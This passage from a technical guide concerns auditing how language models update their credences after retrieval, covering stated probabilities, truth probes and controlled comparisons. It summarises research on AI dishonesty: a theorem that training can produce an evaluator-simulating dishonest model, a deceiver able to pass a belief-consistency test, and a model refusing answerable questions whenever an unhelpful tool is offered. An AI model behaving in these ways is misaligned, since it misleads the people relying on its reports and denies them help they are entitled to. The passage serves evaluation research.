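In the alternative format, the model gave five estimates with weights, and Jhang took the weighted average. The table shows the effect on four of the configurations. An extreme answer is at most 5% or at least 95%.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
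| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. The stronger models in the table lost little or no movement, but the two small ones lost 43% and 68% of theirs. Qwen3-8B also moved the wrong way after 34% of strengthening sentences, compared with 14% when it gave one estimate. An auditor who used this format with a small model could therefore mistake the format's lower sensitivity for caution in the model. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight preserved more movement than the weighted average did, although Jhang thought of this comparison after seeing the results.

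Jhang also varied the words introducing the new sentence. The standard version began "Here is something else you learned", and the other began "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The study did not establish a reduction for the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

Reasonably giving hearsay less weight would shrink the changes without reversing any. With hearsay, however, movements in the wrong direction rose from 16% to 22% of updates for OLMo-2 and from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and also increased in the five other configurations where Jhang compared these rates. In one pair about college football players, the weakening sentence claimed that they were all 10 years old. A version of Gemma 4 lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when it "learned" this, but raised it to 100% when "someone said" it.

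Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply that the speaker has doubts, or may lead the model to reason about the conversation instead of the sentence's content. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also tested only one hearsay wording, and "you learned" itself signals that the sentence is true.

The dataset's labels give the correct direction of each update but not its correct size, so the study does not show whether an update of 16 points is too small or one of 29 points is too large. The direction labels are also imperfect, because people who checked the original dataset judged about 8.9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening. With the standard wording, between 45% and 77% of the reversals were 10 points or less, which is about the size of the noise in the small models.

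### The probabilities of "true" and "false"

The token method is the one that Hofweber and colleagues use with "yes" and "no", based on the model's probabilities for its next word before it writes anything. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts "True" and "Yes" as true words and "False" and "No" as false words:

credence = p(true words) ÷ (p(true words) + p(false words))

If the true words have a total probability of 0.54 and the false words 0.06, the credence is 0.90. This takes one pass through the model and involves no rounding. But totals of 0.009 and 0.001 would also give 0.90, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else. The auditor should therefore record the totals as well as the ratio. In the same study, one model gave no usable probability to any of these words because its chat format inserts fixed text before an answer.

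The method also works poorly for models that reason before answering. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities do not measure the probability of such a model's final answer. A search tool might change the conclusion the model reaches after reasoning but barely change its immediate answer.

A larger problem for a before-and-after comparison is that token probabilities depend on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of an answer's own words, rather than of "true" and "false", while keeping the answer the same and changing only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the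 context also reversed whether the token probability or the stated number was better calibrated. Placing an article before a question also changes the preceding text, so some of the resulting change in token probability may have nothing to do with the article's content.

The better method can also depend on the language. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.561 for stated numbers and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. The two methods used different prompts, which led to the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions, so the two confidence scores were often for different answers. A fixed list of true-or-false claims avoids this problem because both methods then measure confidence in the same statement.

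### Repeated answers and second models

Measuring answer frequency requires only the model's text output, but it takes many runs. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used ten runs per question. With ten independent runs, an observed frequency near 0.50 has a standard error of 0.16, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 runs.

More runs do not fix the main weakness: a model can answer consistently while being uncertain. If its credence in a claim is 0.70 and it must answer "true" or "false", "true" is always the better answer, so the frequency is 1.00 and stays there if the credence rises to 0.95. This is the same 100% ceiling as before, but frequencies reach it at a much lower credence. This may partly explain why, in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it was so easy to overturn answers that a model had gotten right 30 times out of 30. Frequencies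 are more useful for open questions, such as which town a railroad starts in, because the spread of answers shows which alternatives the model gives some credence.

A second model is useful when a report or recommendation gives no probability. For example, the second model might read "the drug is likely to help" and estimate that the first model's credence is 0.75. The second model's own views can distort that estimate. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when they believed the statement it accompanied. A second model that already believes the drug helps may therefore overestimate the first model's confidence in it.

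*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a judging prompt that instructs the second model to ignore factual accuracy and assess only the text. The second model's own beliefs about the claim may still affect its assessment. Replacing the claim with a neutral label, as in "Statement A is likely to be true", helps guard against this because the second model has no prior beliefs about A.

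### Choices

An action reveals a credence if the best option depends on how probable the claim is. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) turns one probability threshold into several equivalent decisions. For a threshold of 0.25, a model could decide whether to pay 100 to insure against a loss of 400, or whether to stake 100 on a bet with a net gain of 300. If only the expected payoff matters, the insurance and the bet are both worthwhile when the probability exceeds 0.25. The auditor varies the threshold and looks for the point where the model changes its choice.

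Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A model that acts at 20% but not at 33.3% has a credence between the two. A rise from 22% to 32% would not change any of its choices, so measuring credence more finely requires more thresholds.

Preferences can also distort the result. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet, though the strongest models showed little of this effect. The names of the actions may also matter. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that could move right, left, up or down, and found that they favoured some moves given the prompt alone. Before reasoning, the agents gave the move they eventually made an average probability of 0.66 when it was to the right, but 0.14 when it was up or down.

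### Testing whether a stated belief drives choices

If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about a claim, the model's actions should give no further information about whether the claim is true. Yamin and colleagues tested this by asking a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asking it for a diagnosis from the same evidence. They then checked whether the diagnosis helped predict the patient's true condition better than the stated probability alone.

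Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.30 each, and 30 of them are ill. In its separate decisions, it diagnoses 40 as ill and the other 60 as healthy. If 0.30 was a complete summary of what it knew, about 30% of each group should be ill. If 18 of the 40 are ill but only 12 of the 60, the rates are 45% and 20%, and the decisions contain information that the number left out. In symbols, the test asks whether action a is independent of the true state θ given the stated belief p:

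a ⊥ θ | p

The auditor does not need to know how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, because those preferences affect how many of the 100 patients it diagnoses but not its ability to tell which ones are ill. Yamin and colleagues prove this for a broad class of roughly rational decision makers, including those whose choices are partly random, and show that risk aversion cannot explain a failure either.

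They ran the test on heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant crying, using GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To judge the size of the failures, they trained a statistical model to predict the patient's condition from the stated probability, then added the language model's decision as an input. For Llama, adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 15%. The reductions for the other three were 5 to 6%, and the 95% interval excluded zero only for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The average reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%.

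A failure could come from rounding rather than from the model hiding something. If the model reports both 0.27 and 0.33 as 0.30, its decisions could still separate the two groups of patients. The failures remained after the stated numbers were recalibrated, but that does not rule out rounding, because recalibration cannot restore the detail that rounding removes.

A system that states random numbers and takes random actions would also pass this test, because its actions contain no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that as the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are better when the condition is present. The results clearly met this requirement in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one, Llama on fever. The other six were consistent with choices that never shifted the wrong way but sometimes did not shift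 at all. A model that meets both requirements behaves like some decision maker who really holds the stated beliefs, though a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could do the same.

The test works only on claims known to be true or false, so it cannot directly validate the model's reported credence in the dementia claim. An auditor could run it on settled medical questions and, if the model fails badly, consider the model's choices as well as its stated numbers on open questions. The same question arises when a model with a search tool decides whether to search again.

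### Reporting a document and endorsing it

A prompt that begins "Based on the article, how likely is it that…" can be read as two different questions. One is whether the article reports that the drug lowers the risk of dementia, and the right answer might be 0.98. The other is whether the drug does lower the risk, for which the evidence supported 0.56. A model can give both answers without contradiction, so an auditor who took 0.98 as the posterior would wrongly record a large overreaction.

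*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) lists ten instructions for making a model answer from a passage. Some plainly ask for the passage's answer rather than the truth, such as those telling the model to follow the passage "even if it is false" or to treat it as hypothetically accurate. Another is the innocuous "Answer the question based on the context." If a search tool's standard instructions include a similar line, turning on the tool changes what the model is asked as well as the evidence it has.

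The required answer format also matters. In the same experiments, asking for a one-word answer added 4 to 12 points, depending on the model. In one longer answer, Gemma stated a planted falsehood, that Yerevan is the capital city of Munich, and then retracted it, which a one-word answer leaves no room to do.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented false claims in 19 kinds of wording and asked yes-or-no questions about them. They counted a model as accepting that London is the capital of France only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris. Across 16 models, appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were unusually effective, while claims introduced with "My brother believes" or weakened with "might" were unusually ineffective. These differences look like judgements about how far to trust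 a speaker, but yes-or-no questions cannot distinguish such judgements from answers that only follow a supposition. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also raised acceptance, and there "yes" is arguably the correct answer and shows nothing about what the model believes.

Asking the model where its answer came from helps only a little. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo". The experimenters then removed or replaced the document and asked whether the answer had come from the context or from the model's own knowledge. None of the four models changed its report in response to these edits. The report may well be correct about where the answer came from, but it is not a credence, because a model can take an answer from a document it considers absurd.

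A second model can check a response for signs that the first model endorses a claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts implanted in models, prompts a judge model to decide whether a response shows independent knowledge or is "just going along with assumptions" in the task. This is harder to judge after a search, because any detail that looks like independent knowledge may have come from the retrieved article.

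The instruction can also bias the answer to a direct question about belief. *Confidently Deceptive* told models to give false answers, so a low credence reported under that instruction might only have reflected compliance with it. The experimenters therefore asked again in a new conversation that contained only the question and the model's final answer. An auditor measuring a posterior has to keep the article, because it is the evidence, but can remove the instruction to rely on it and any earlier answers. The auditor can then ask, in separate calls, "What probability does the article support?" and "Considering the article and everything else you know, what is the probability that the claim is true?"

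Even the first of those questions is ambiguous, since it could be about what the article claims or how strong its evidence is. "Does the article state that the claim is true?" is safer. The auditor can quickly check the pair of questions with a planted falsehood. After reading a document that says Tokyo is the capital of France, the model should give a probability near 1 for the question about the document and near 0 for the question about the world. If both are near 1, the model may believe almost anything it reads, or it may be interpreting the question about the world as another question about the document. The auditor should try other wordings before concluding that the model is too credulous.

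## Reading probabilities from internal activations

A model's answer may merely follow a document or an instruction, so some researchers try to read the model's own assessment of a claim from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually use a truth probe, which estimates from those numbers whether a statement is true.

### Building a truth probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built probes in a fairly standard way. They ran 1,594 simple statements, half of them true and half false, through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at each statement's final full stop. One statement was "The city of Paris is in France." The full stop is a natural place to look for information about whether the whole statement is true, because each token receives information only from the tokens before it. The model has 32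 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token.

For a given layer, logistic regression finds 4,096 weights that make a weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones. If h is a statement's activations, m the average over the training statements and w the weights, then:

score = w · (h − m)

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The probe's weights define a "truth direction" in the space of activations. Poulis and colleagues trained the probe on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478. They measured success by the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

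The probe was nearly perfect on this test from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it got negated statements backwards, classing "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The same training produced a probe that handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. An auditor should therefore try many layers and choose between them by testing the probes on negations and unfamiliar subjects, as well as on more statements of the original kind.

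Claims that take several steps to check are harder to probe. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain some of the information, but in a different direction. This suggests that probes may do poorly on the dementia claim, which requires weighing evidence rather than recalling a fact.

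### Turning the score into a credence

The formula produces a number between 0 and 1, but a probe can rank statements perfectly while its 0.90 means nothing like 90%. The usual remedy is to take another set of labelled statements and fit two constants, a and b:

log odds = a × score + b

Suppose reading the news article raises the drug claim's score by 2.2. If a is 0.5, the log odds rose by 1.1, which a likelihood ratio of 3 would justify. Without calibration, the same 2.2 rise would look like a response to a likelihood ratio of 9. The constant b cancels out of the before-and-after difference if the same calibration holds in both contexts. A probe can also learn calibration during training. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) cites a method called PING that does this and reports cutting calibration error on a set of medical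 exam questions by up to 96%.

Calibration fits a probe's scores to how often statements are true, rather than to how strongly the model believes them. If the model has a credence of 0.95 in a group of statements but only 70% are true, a well-calibrated probe would give them 0.70 and hide the overconfidence that the auditor wants to find. A probe calibrated on settled facts also may not be well calibrated on open questions. One partial check is to add claims the model could not know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", and see whether the probe gives them about 0.50.

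### Four standards for calling it a belief

The stars example comes from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in which Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

An accurate probe decodes values that are mostly right on claims the model ought to know. The test uses settled, unambiguous facts, including negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a dataset of common facts, the accuracy of an earlier kind of probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because the probe could be tracking a property that coincides with truth on every usable test set, such as being true and easy to verify online.

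Coherence requires the values to follow the rules of probability and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. The negation and rewording checks used to choose claims can also test coherence. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". One method, contrast-consistent search, trains probes without truth labels to give a claim and its negation scores that add up to 1. But many properties besides truth are coherent, so a probe that tracks whether most Westerners believe a claim would also pass these checks fairly well.

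Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. The auditor can check this by training a probe on claims about cities and testing it on claims about medicine. If the model stored truth along one direction but reversed that direction for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as a different decoding scheme for those subjects.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on an internal state when producing its output, since information can be readable in the activations but have little effect on the answer. Researchers can test this by altering the state and observing how the model's behaviour changes. In one illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

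Probes on recent models do reasonably well against these standards. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that probes were highly accurate in large models and that altering activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on varied data produced directions that agreed across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which is a problem for an audit that depends on exact probabilities.

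All of this concerns a model's beliefs at a single moment. A before-and-after audit depends on how those beliefs should relate to the model's beliefs later in the same conversation, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave open.

### A truth direction that reversed during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each so that the opposite answer was correct, which meant a probe could not succeed just by recognising the word "yes". The researchers filtered the results by hand. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of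 a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

The researchers supplied both answers to every question in turn and recorded the activations at the word "yes" or "no". This let them examine answers that the model would never have given itself. They trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions, kept 10% for testing, and summarised the results with a margin:

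margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, and the sum covers all the questions in a set. If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative total means that, on balance, the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Taking the difference between the two scores removes any shift that affects both answers equally, which is useful because the scores of all answers drifted towards "non-factual" in one of the conversations. However, the margin is not a credence, and one question with a large gap in the wrong direction can outweigh several with small gaps in the right direction.

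Lampinen and colleagues first tried a short prompt in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. A few examples follow, such as the model stating that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After this prompt, the probe's margin on unrelated science questions turned negative. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. They retrained it with opposite-day versions of the generic questions included, labelled according to the facts, and used this more robust probe for the main experiments.

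The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had written the model's side. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end of each, the margin for questions on the conversation's topic had reversed to negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of Gemma's answers changed in a similar way.

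| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra result is more informative, because people dispute the right answer to some questions about machine consciousness. The fall on identity questions also shows that an auditor can't assume a claim is unaffected because it looks generic. A model that has been calling itself a god may well answer differently when asked whether it is a language model.

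The reversal was similar when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation instead of receiving a script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Stories had much less effect. The representations hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed only somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious. Reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version changed little, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

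Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. They used a different direction for this, read just before the model answers, that predicts whether it will say "yes". With no preceding conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no" to chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, steering had much the same effect as with no preceding conversation. Steering that works in one context therefore may not have the same effect in another, even a similar one.

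### What a reversed score could mean

Suppose a probe gives the dementia claim 0.30 at first and 0.90 after the model has read some articles and written an enthusiastic summary. The model may have changed its belief, or it may be playing the role of an enthusiast, in which case the score might fall again when someone asks for a critical review. Or the probe's direction may no longer represent truth in this context, which would make the change in the score a measurement error.

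Lampinen and colleagues favour role-playing as the explanation for their results, mainly because the representations changed with the speaker in the scripted argument. They also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the scores for chakra questions moved much of the way back. A settled change of belief would probably be harder to reverse. Still, people sometimes change their minds when asked to review what they have said, so the reversal suggests role-playing but doesn't prove it.

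For someone relying on the model, it may matter less than it seems whether the model has changed its belief or is playing a role. Neither a scripted conversation nor an enthusiastic summary is evidence about dementia, so a rise in probability caused by either is unjustified. An auditor most needs to rule out measurement error, because it would mean the rise came from the probe and not the model.

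### Controls that narrow the explanations

Training a probe across several contexts makes it less sensitive to irrelevant text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compared a probe's score for an answer to a school science question with its score after a relevant premise, an unrelated premise or random characters was added. With a probe trained without premises on Llama 2 7B, random characters moved the score on average 1.04 times as much as a relevant premise did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, partly because the new probe responded more to relevant premises. Even with this clear improvement, an irrelevant article would still look like substantial evidence.

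Instructions placed before a statement can also change the truth direction. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Is the following correct?" before the statement gave truth directions almost at right angles to the originals. An auditor should keep the surrounding instructions the same in both readings, or include both versions in training.

If the contexts added to the training data include articles that misled the model, and the labels still follow the facts, the probe may learn to ignore the belief changes that the audit is meant to detect. The added contexts should therefore give the model no reason to change its beliefs, as with irrelevant text. Even the opposite-day training assumed that the game changed the model's answers but not its beliefs.

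Measuring both generic and topic-relevant claims helps to detect a probe that has failed altogether. Lampinen and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search often did worse than chance even on generic questions after a long conversation, so its readings on chakras meant little. Their supervised probe kept working on generic questions, which makes a general failure unlikely, but it could still have failed on chakras alone. In that case, the representation would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, because which way to read the direction would depend on the conversation rather than the subject.

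Another reason to match the generic control claims to the dementia claim, in source as well as wording, is that truth probes can fail when the text changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) shows that truth probes perform worse as statements look less like typical text, and that one type of probe declined much more sharply in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in smaller ones. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that changing the language style left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a change of text collection caused failures.

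The stability of a probe's classifications also depends on its training statements. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) retrains a probe after changing the labels of statements that are neither true nor false, and counts how many true statements the probe no longer classifies as true. An auditor could run the same test before interpreting a change in a probe's output. If relabelling a few of these statements shifts the probability of the dementia claim as much as the article does, the probe is too unstable to measure belief change.

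Causal intervention tests whether the model uses the direction to draw conclusions. When Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama 2 13B's representation of a premise towards falsehood, the probability read along the same direction fell by up to about ten percentage points for answers the premise supported, and rose for answers it contradicted. The equivalent test in the drug audit would be to shift the model's representation of "the trial was well conducted" towards falsehood and check whether the probability of the dementia claim also falls. If it does, the model probably still uses the direction in inference after the search.

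This does not separate belief from role, because a model playing an enthusiast would also draw conclusions from what it was treating as true. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) denies that probing and steering act on concepts at all, and links probe scores to representations conditioned on the model's answers. A direction that tracked the coming answer would pass many of these controls but give the auditor little information beyond the answer itself. Having the model argue against the drug and then reading the score again would help distinguish belief from role-playing. If the score stays at 0.90 whichever side the model argues, role-playing becomes a poor explanation.

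### Could training guarantee honest answers?

Auditors would have less need for probes if developers could train a model to report its beliefs honestly. Getting an AI system to do this, even about facts its developers cannot observe, is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee such honesty.

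Their main theorem concerns a system that answers questions and receives a reward when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. It assumes that:

- the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it;
- the training method is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training, so it might produce any of them.

The framework also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it directly observes. An honest answer is the one the system considers most probable, so a system with a credence of 0.56 in the drug claim would be honest to say the claim is true.

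Under these conditions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. In training, this answer is always the true one, so simulating the evaluator earns the same full reward as answering honestly. The two policies give different answers only when the evaluator is wrong, which happens only after feedback has stopped. For example, doctors might correctly grade a model's answers about settled trials. The model might later read a misleading article and recognise a flaw that the doctors would miss. An honest model would report its own view, but a simulator would report the doctors' mistaken one.

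The theorem shows only that this may happen. It relies heavily on the indifference assumption, since a method that cannot tell two systems apart can't guarantee which one it produces. It does not cover a method that favours honest systems for some other reason. A companion theorem reaches a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then, under some further technical conditions, every system that performs optimally is dishonest.

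Both theorems concern training on feedback about behaviour, so neither shows that reading beliefs from activations is impossible. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide better feedback. But probes face a similar ambiguity, because people can label only the claims they can check. On those claims, "true" and "informed people would judge this true" have the same labels, and a probe could learn either. An auditor can partly distinguish the two by including settled facts that most people get wrong. This would expose a probe that follows popular opinion, but not one that follows what experts would say. Nobody has a label for the dementia claim that could show which of the two a probe has learned.

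## Designing the before-and-after comparison

Random variation, a longer prompt and the mere presence of a search tool can all change the credences the auditor reads, whether from the model's answers or its activations. To separate these causes from the effect of the articles, the auditor measures the model's credences in the same claims under several conditions, called arms.

### Six arms and what they isolate

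The last column of this table shows invented average shifts in log odds, relative to a first reading, for claims like the one about dementia. An encouraging article would support every claim in the example.

| Arm | What the model receives | Compare with | What the difference isolates | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The original prompt again | First reading | Random variation | 0.00 |
| Neutral text | Text unrelated to the claims, as long as the search results | Repeat | Extra length | 0.05 |
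| Tool offered | A description of the search tool, with calls blocked | Repeat | Knowing that the tool exists | 0.15 |
| Empty search | A search that returns nothing | Tool offered | Searching and finding nothing | −0.10 |
| Irrelevant results | Articles on other subjects | Empty search | Receiving any results at all | 0.00 |
| Relevant results | Encouraging articles about the drug | Irrelevant results | What the articles report | 1.35 |

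If the articles have a likelihood ratio of 3, they justify a rise of 1.10. The model's credences rose by 1.35, so an auditor with only a before and an after reading would conclude that it had overweighted the articles. The other arms support a different explanation. Describing the tool raised the credences by 0.15. The empty search then lowered them by 0.25, which is the fall justified by finding no encouraging article, on the figures used earlier. Irrelevant results justify the same fall, but the credences fell by only 0.15, so receiving results of any kind added 0.10. Together, the tool's description and the presence of results account for the whole excess of 0.25, so the model weighed the articles correctly.

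The shift of zero for irrelevant results hides an unjustified rise, because a justified fall cancels it. For the same reason, the gap between relevant and irrelevant results should be 1.35 in this example, not 1.10. These subtractions assume that the effects add up in log odds, which may not be true of real models.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the change between two readings when nothing new has been added. It remains even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

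Rounding can make a model's token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt. A graphics processor handles several prompts at once, and the other prompts affect the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions 50 times alongside other prompts. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The scores that the model converts into probabilities varied by similar amounts throughout, so the noise should be fairly even if token probabilities are expressed as log odds.

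When a model states its credence as a percentage, a one-point change from 98% to 99% is 0.70 in log odds, while one from 50% to 51% is only 0.04. The auditor should therefore measure the noise floor separately for each reading method and for different ranges of starting credence.

It also helps to measure the baseline twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared several modified versions of a model with the original. With one baseline answer per prompt, the versions' scores on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.49, because an unusually good or bad baseline answer shifted them all. Averaging two baseline answers cut the correlation to 0.12. Comparing the two baselines with each other provides a further check, since the true average difference between them is zero. Kaplan's later study, *A Calibrated Instrument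 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), ran this check on 40 model configurations. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two configurations, the number expected by chance.

### Placebo sources

A placebo source is added material, or a tool, that carries no information about the claims. The simplest kind is neutral text, but even that can affect the measurement. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated their confidence in identical pieces of reasoning, and their ratings were higher on average with additional context than in the baseline condition.

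The auditor should test a placebo before relying on it. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) did so with simulated survey respondents. Its placebo text changed their trust in an institution by less than 0.06 of a scale point compared with no text, well within the half-point limit. But another text, written to be mildly positive, had a negative effect. Random filler matches an article's length but not its style. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) acknowledges that its length-matched filler does not reproduce natural dialogue.

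Merely offering a model a tool can have a large effect on its answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory, with and without a related tool that could not help. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. On one question, it correctly answered "anemometer" without the tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast was unaffected. The study measured correct answers rather than credences, but a refusal like Flash-Lite's would leave an auditor with no posterior.

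For the tool-offered arm, the auditor should block tool calls rather than keep only the runs in which the model chose not to search. Models may skip the search when they are already confident, so those runs would cover an unrepresentative set of claims.

The wording of an empty result matters too, because "No articles found" is weak evidence against the drug. "The search service did not respond" is no evidence either way, so it makes a better placebo. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) put an explicit message about absent evidence in the same place in the prompt as the supporting and opposing evidence, so the conditions differed only in the message's content.

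Irrelevant results need to match the relevant ones in length. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a study of legal questions, the first irrelevant texts were about a quarter as long as the retrieved ones, so the experimenters rebuilt them to a median of 2,000 characters, close to the retrieved texts' median of 2,002. Irrelevant text can still affect answers. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model received worked solutions to unrelated problems, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of them. An irrelevant article used in the comparison should therefore contain no probabilities that the model could copy.

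Without this arm, an auditor might credit the articles' content with an effect that any similar text would have had. O'Hare (2026) found in *The Copy Ceiling* that any well-formed block of text from a reference collection led to better answers than no text. The experiment did not establish that the specific content mattered.

### Keeping everything else the same

The auditor should measure the prior and the posterior in separate calls, so that the model does not see its earlier answer. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, when the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated if its first answer was hidden, but it was overconfident by 0.21 if that answer was visible. Deployed assistants usually see their earlier answers, so an auditor may also want to measure this effect in a separate arm.

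The instructions, including the tool's description, should stay fixed. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested three descriptions of the same tool. On one task, Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of episodes, depending on the description. The reasoning setting should stay fixed too. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on a mixture of correct and harmful medical advice and tested it for self-interested behaviour. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than that model.

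Keeping the model fixed is harder, because companies can change what they serve under the same name. During September 2026, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for its training cutoff every day. On six days it answered August 2026 instead of January. On those days it also wrote longer comments and gave proposed reforms an average score of 3.41, compared with 3.67 on other days. A different model or configuration was probably running. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) recorded sudden, lasting changes in the answers of models with no internet access, so news could not have caused them.

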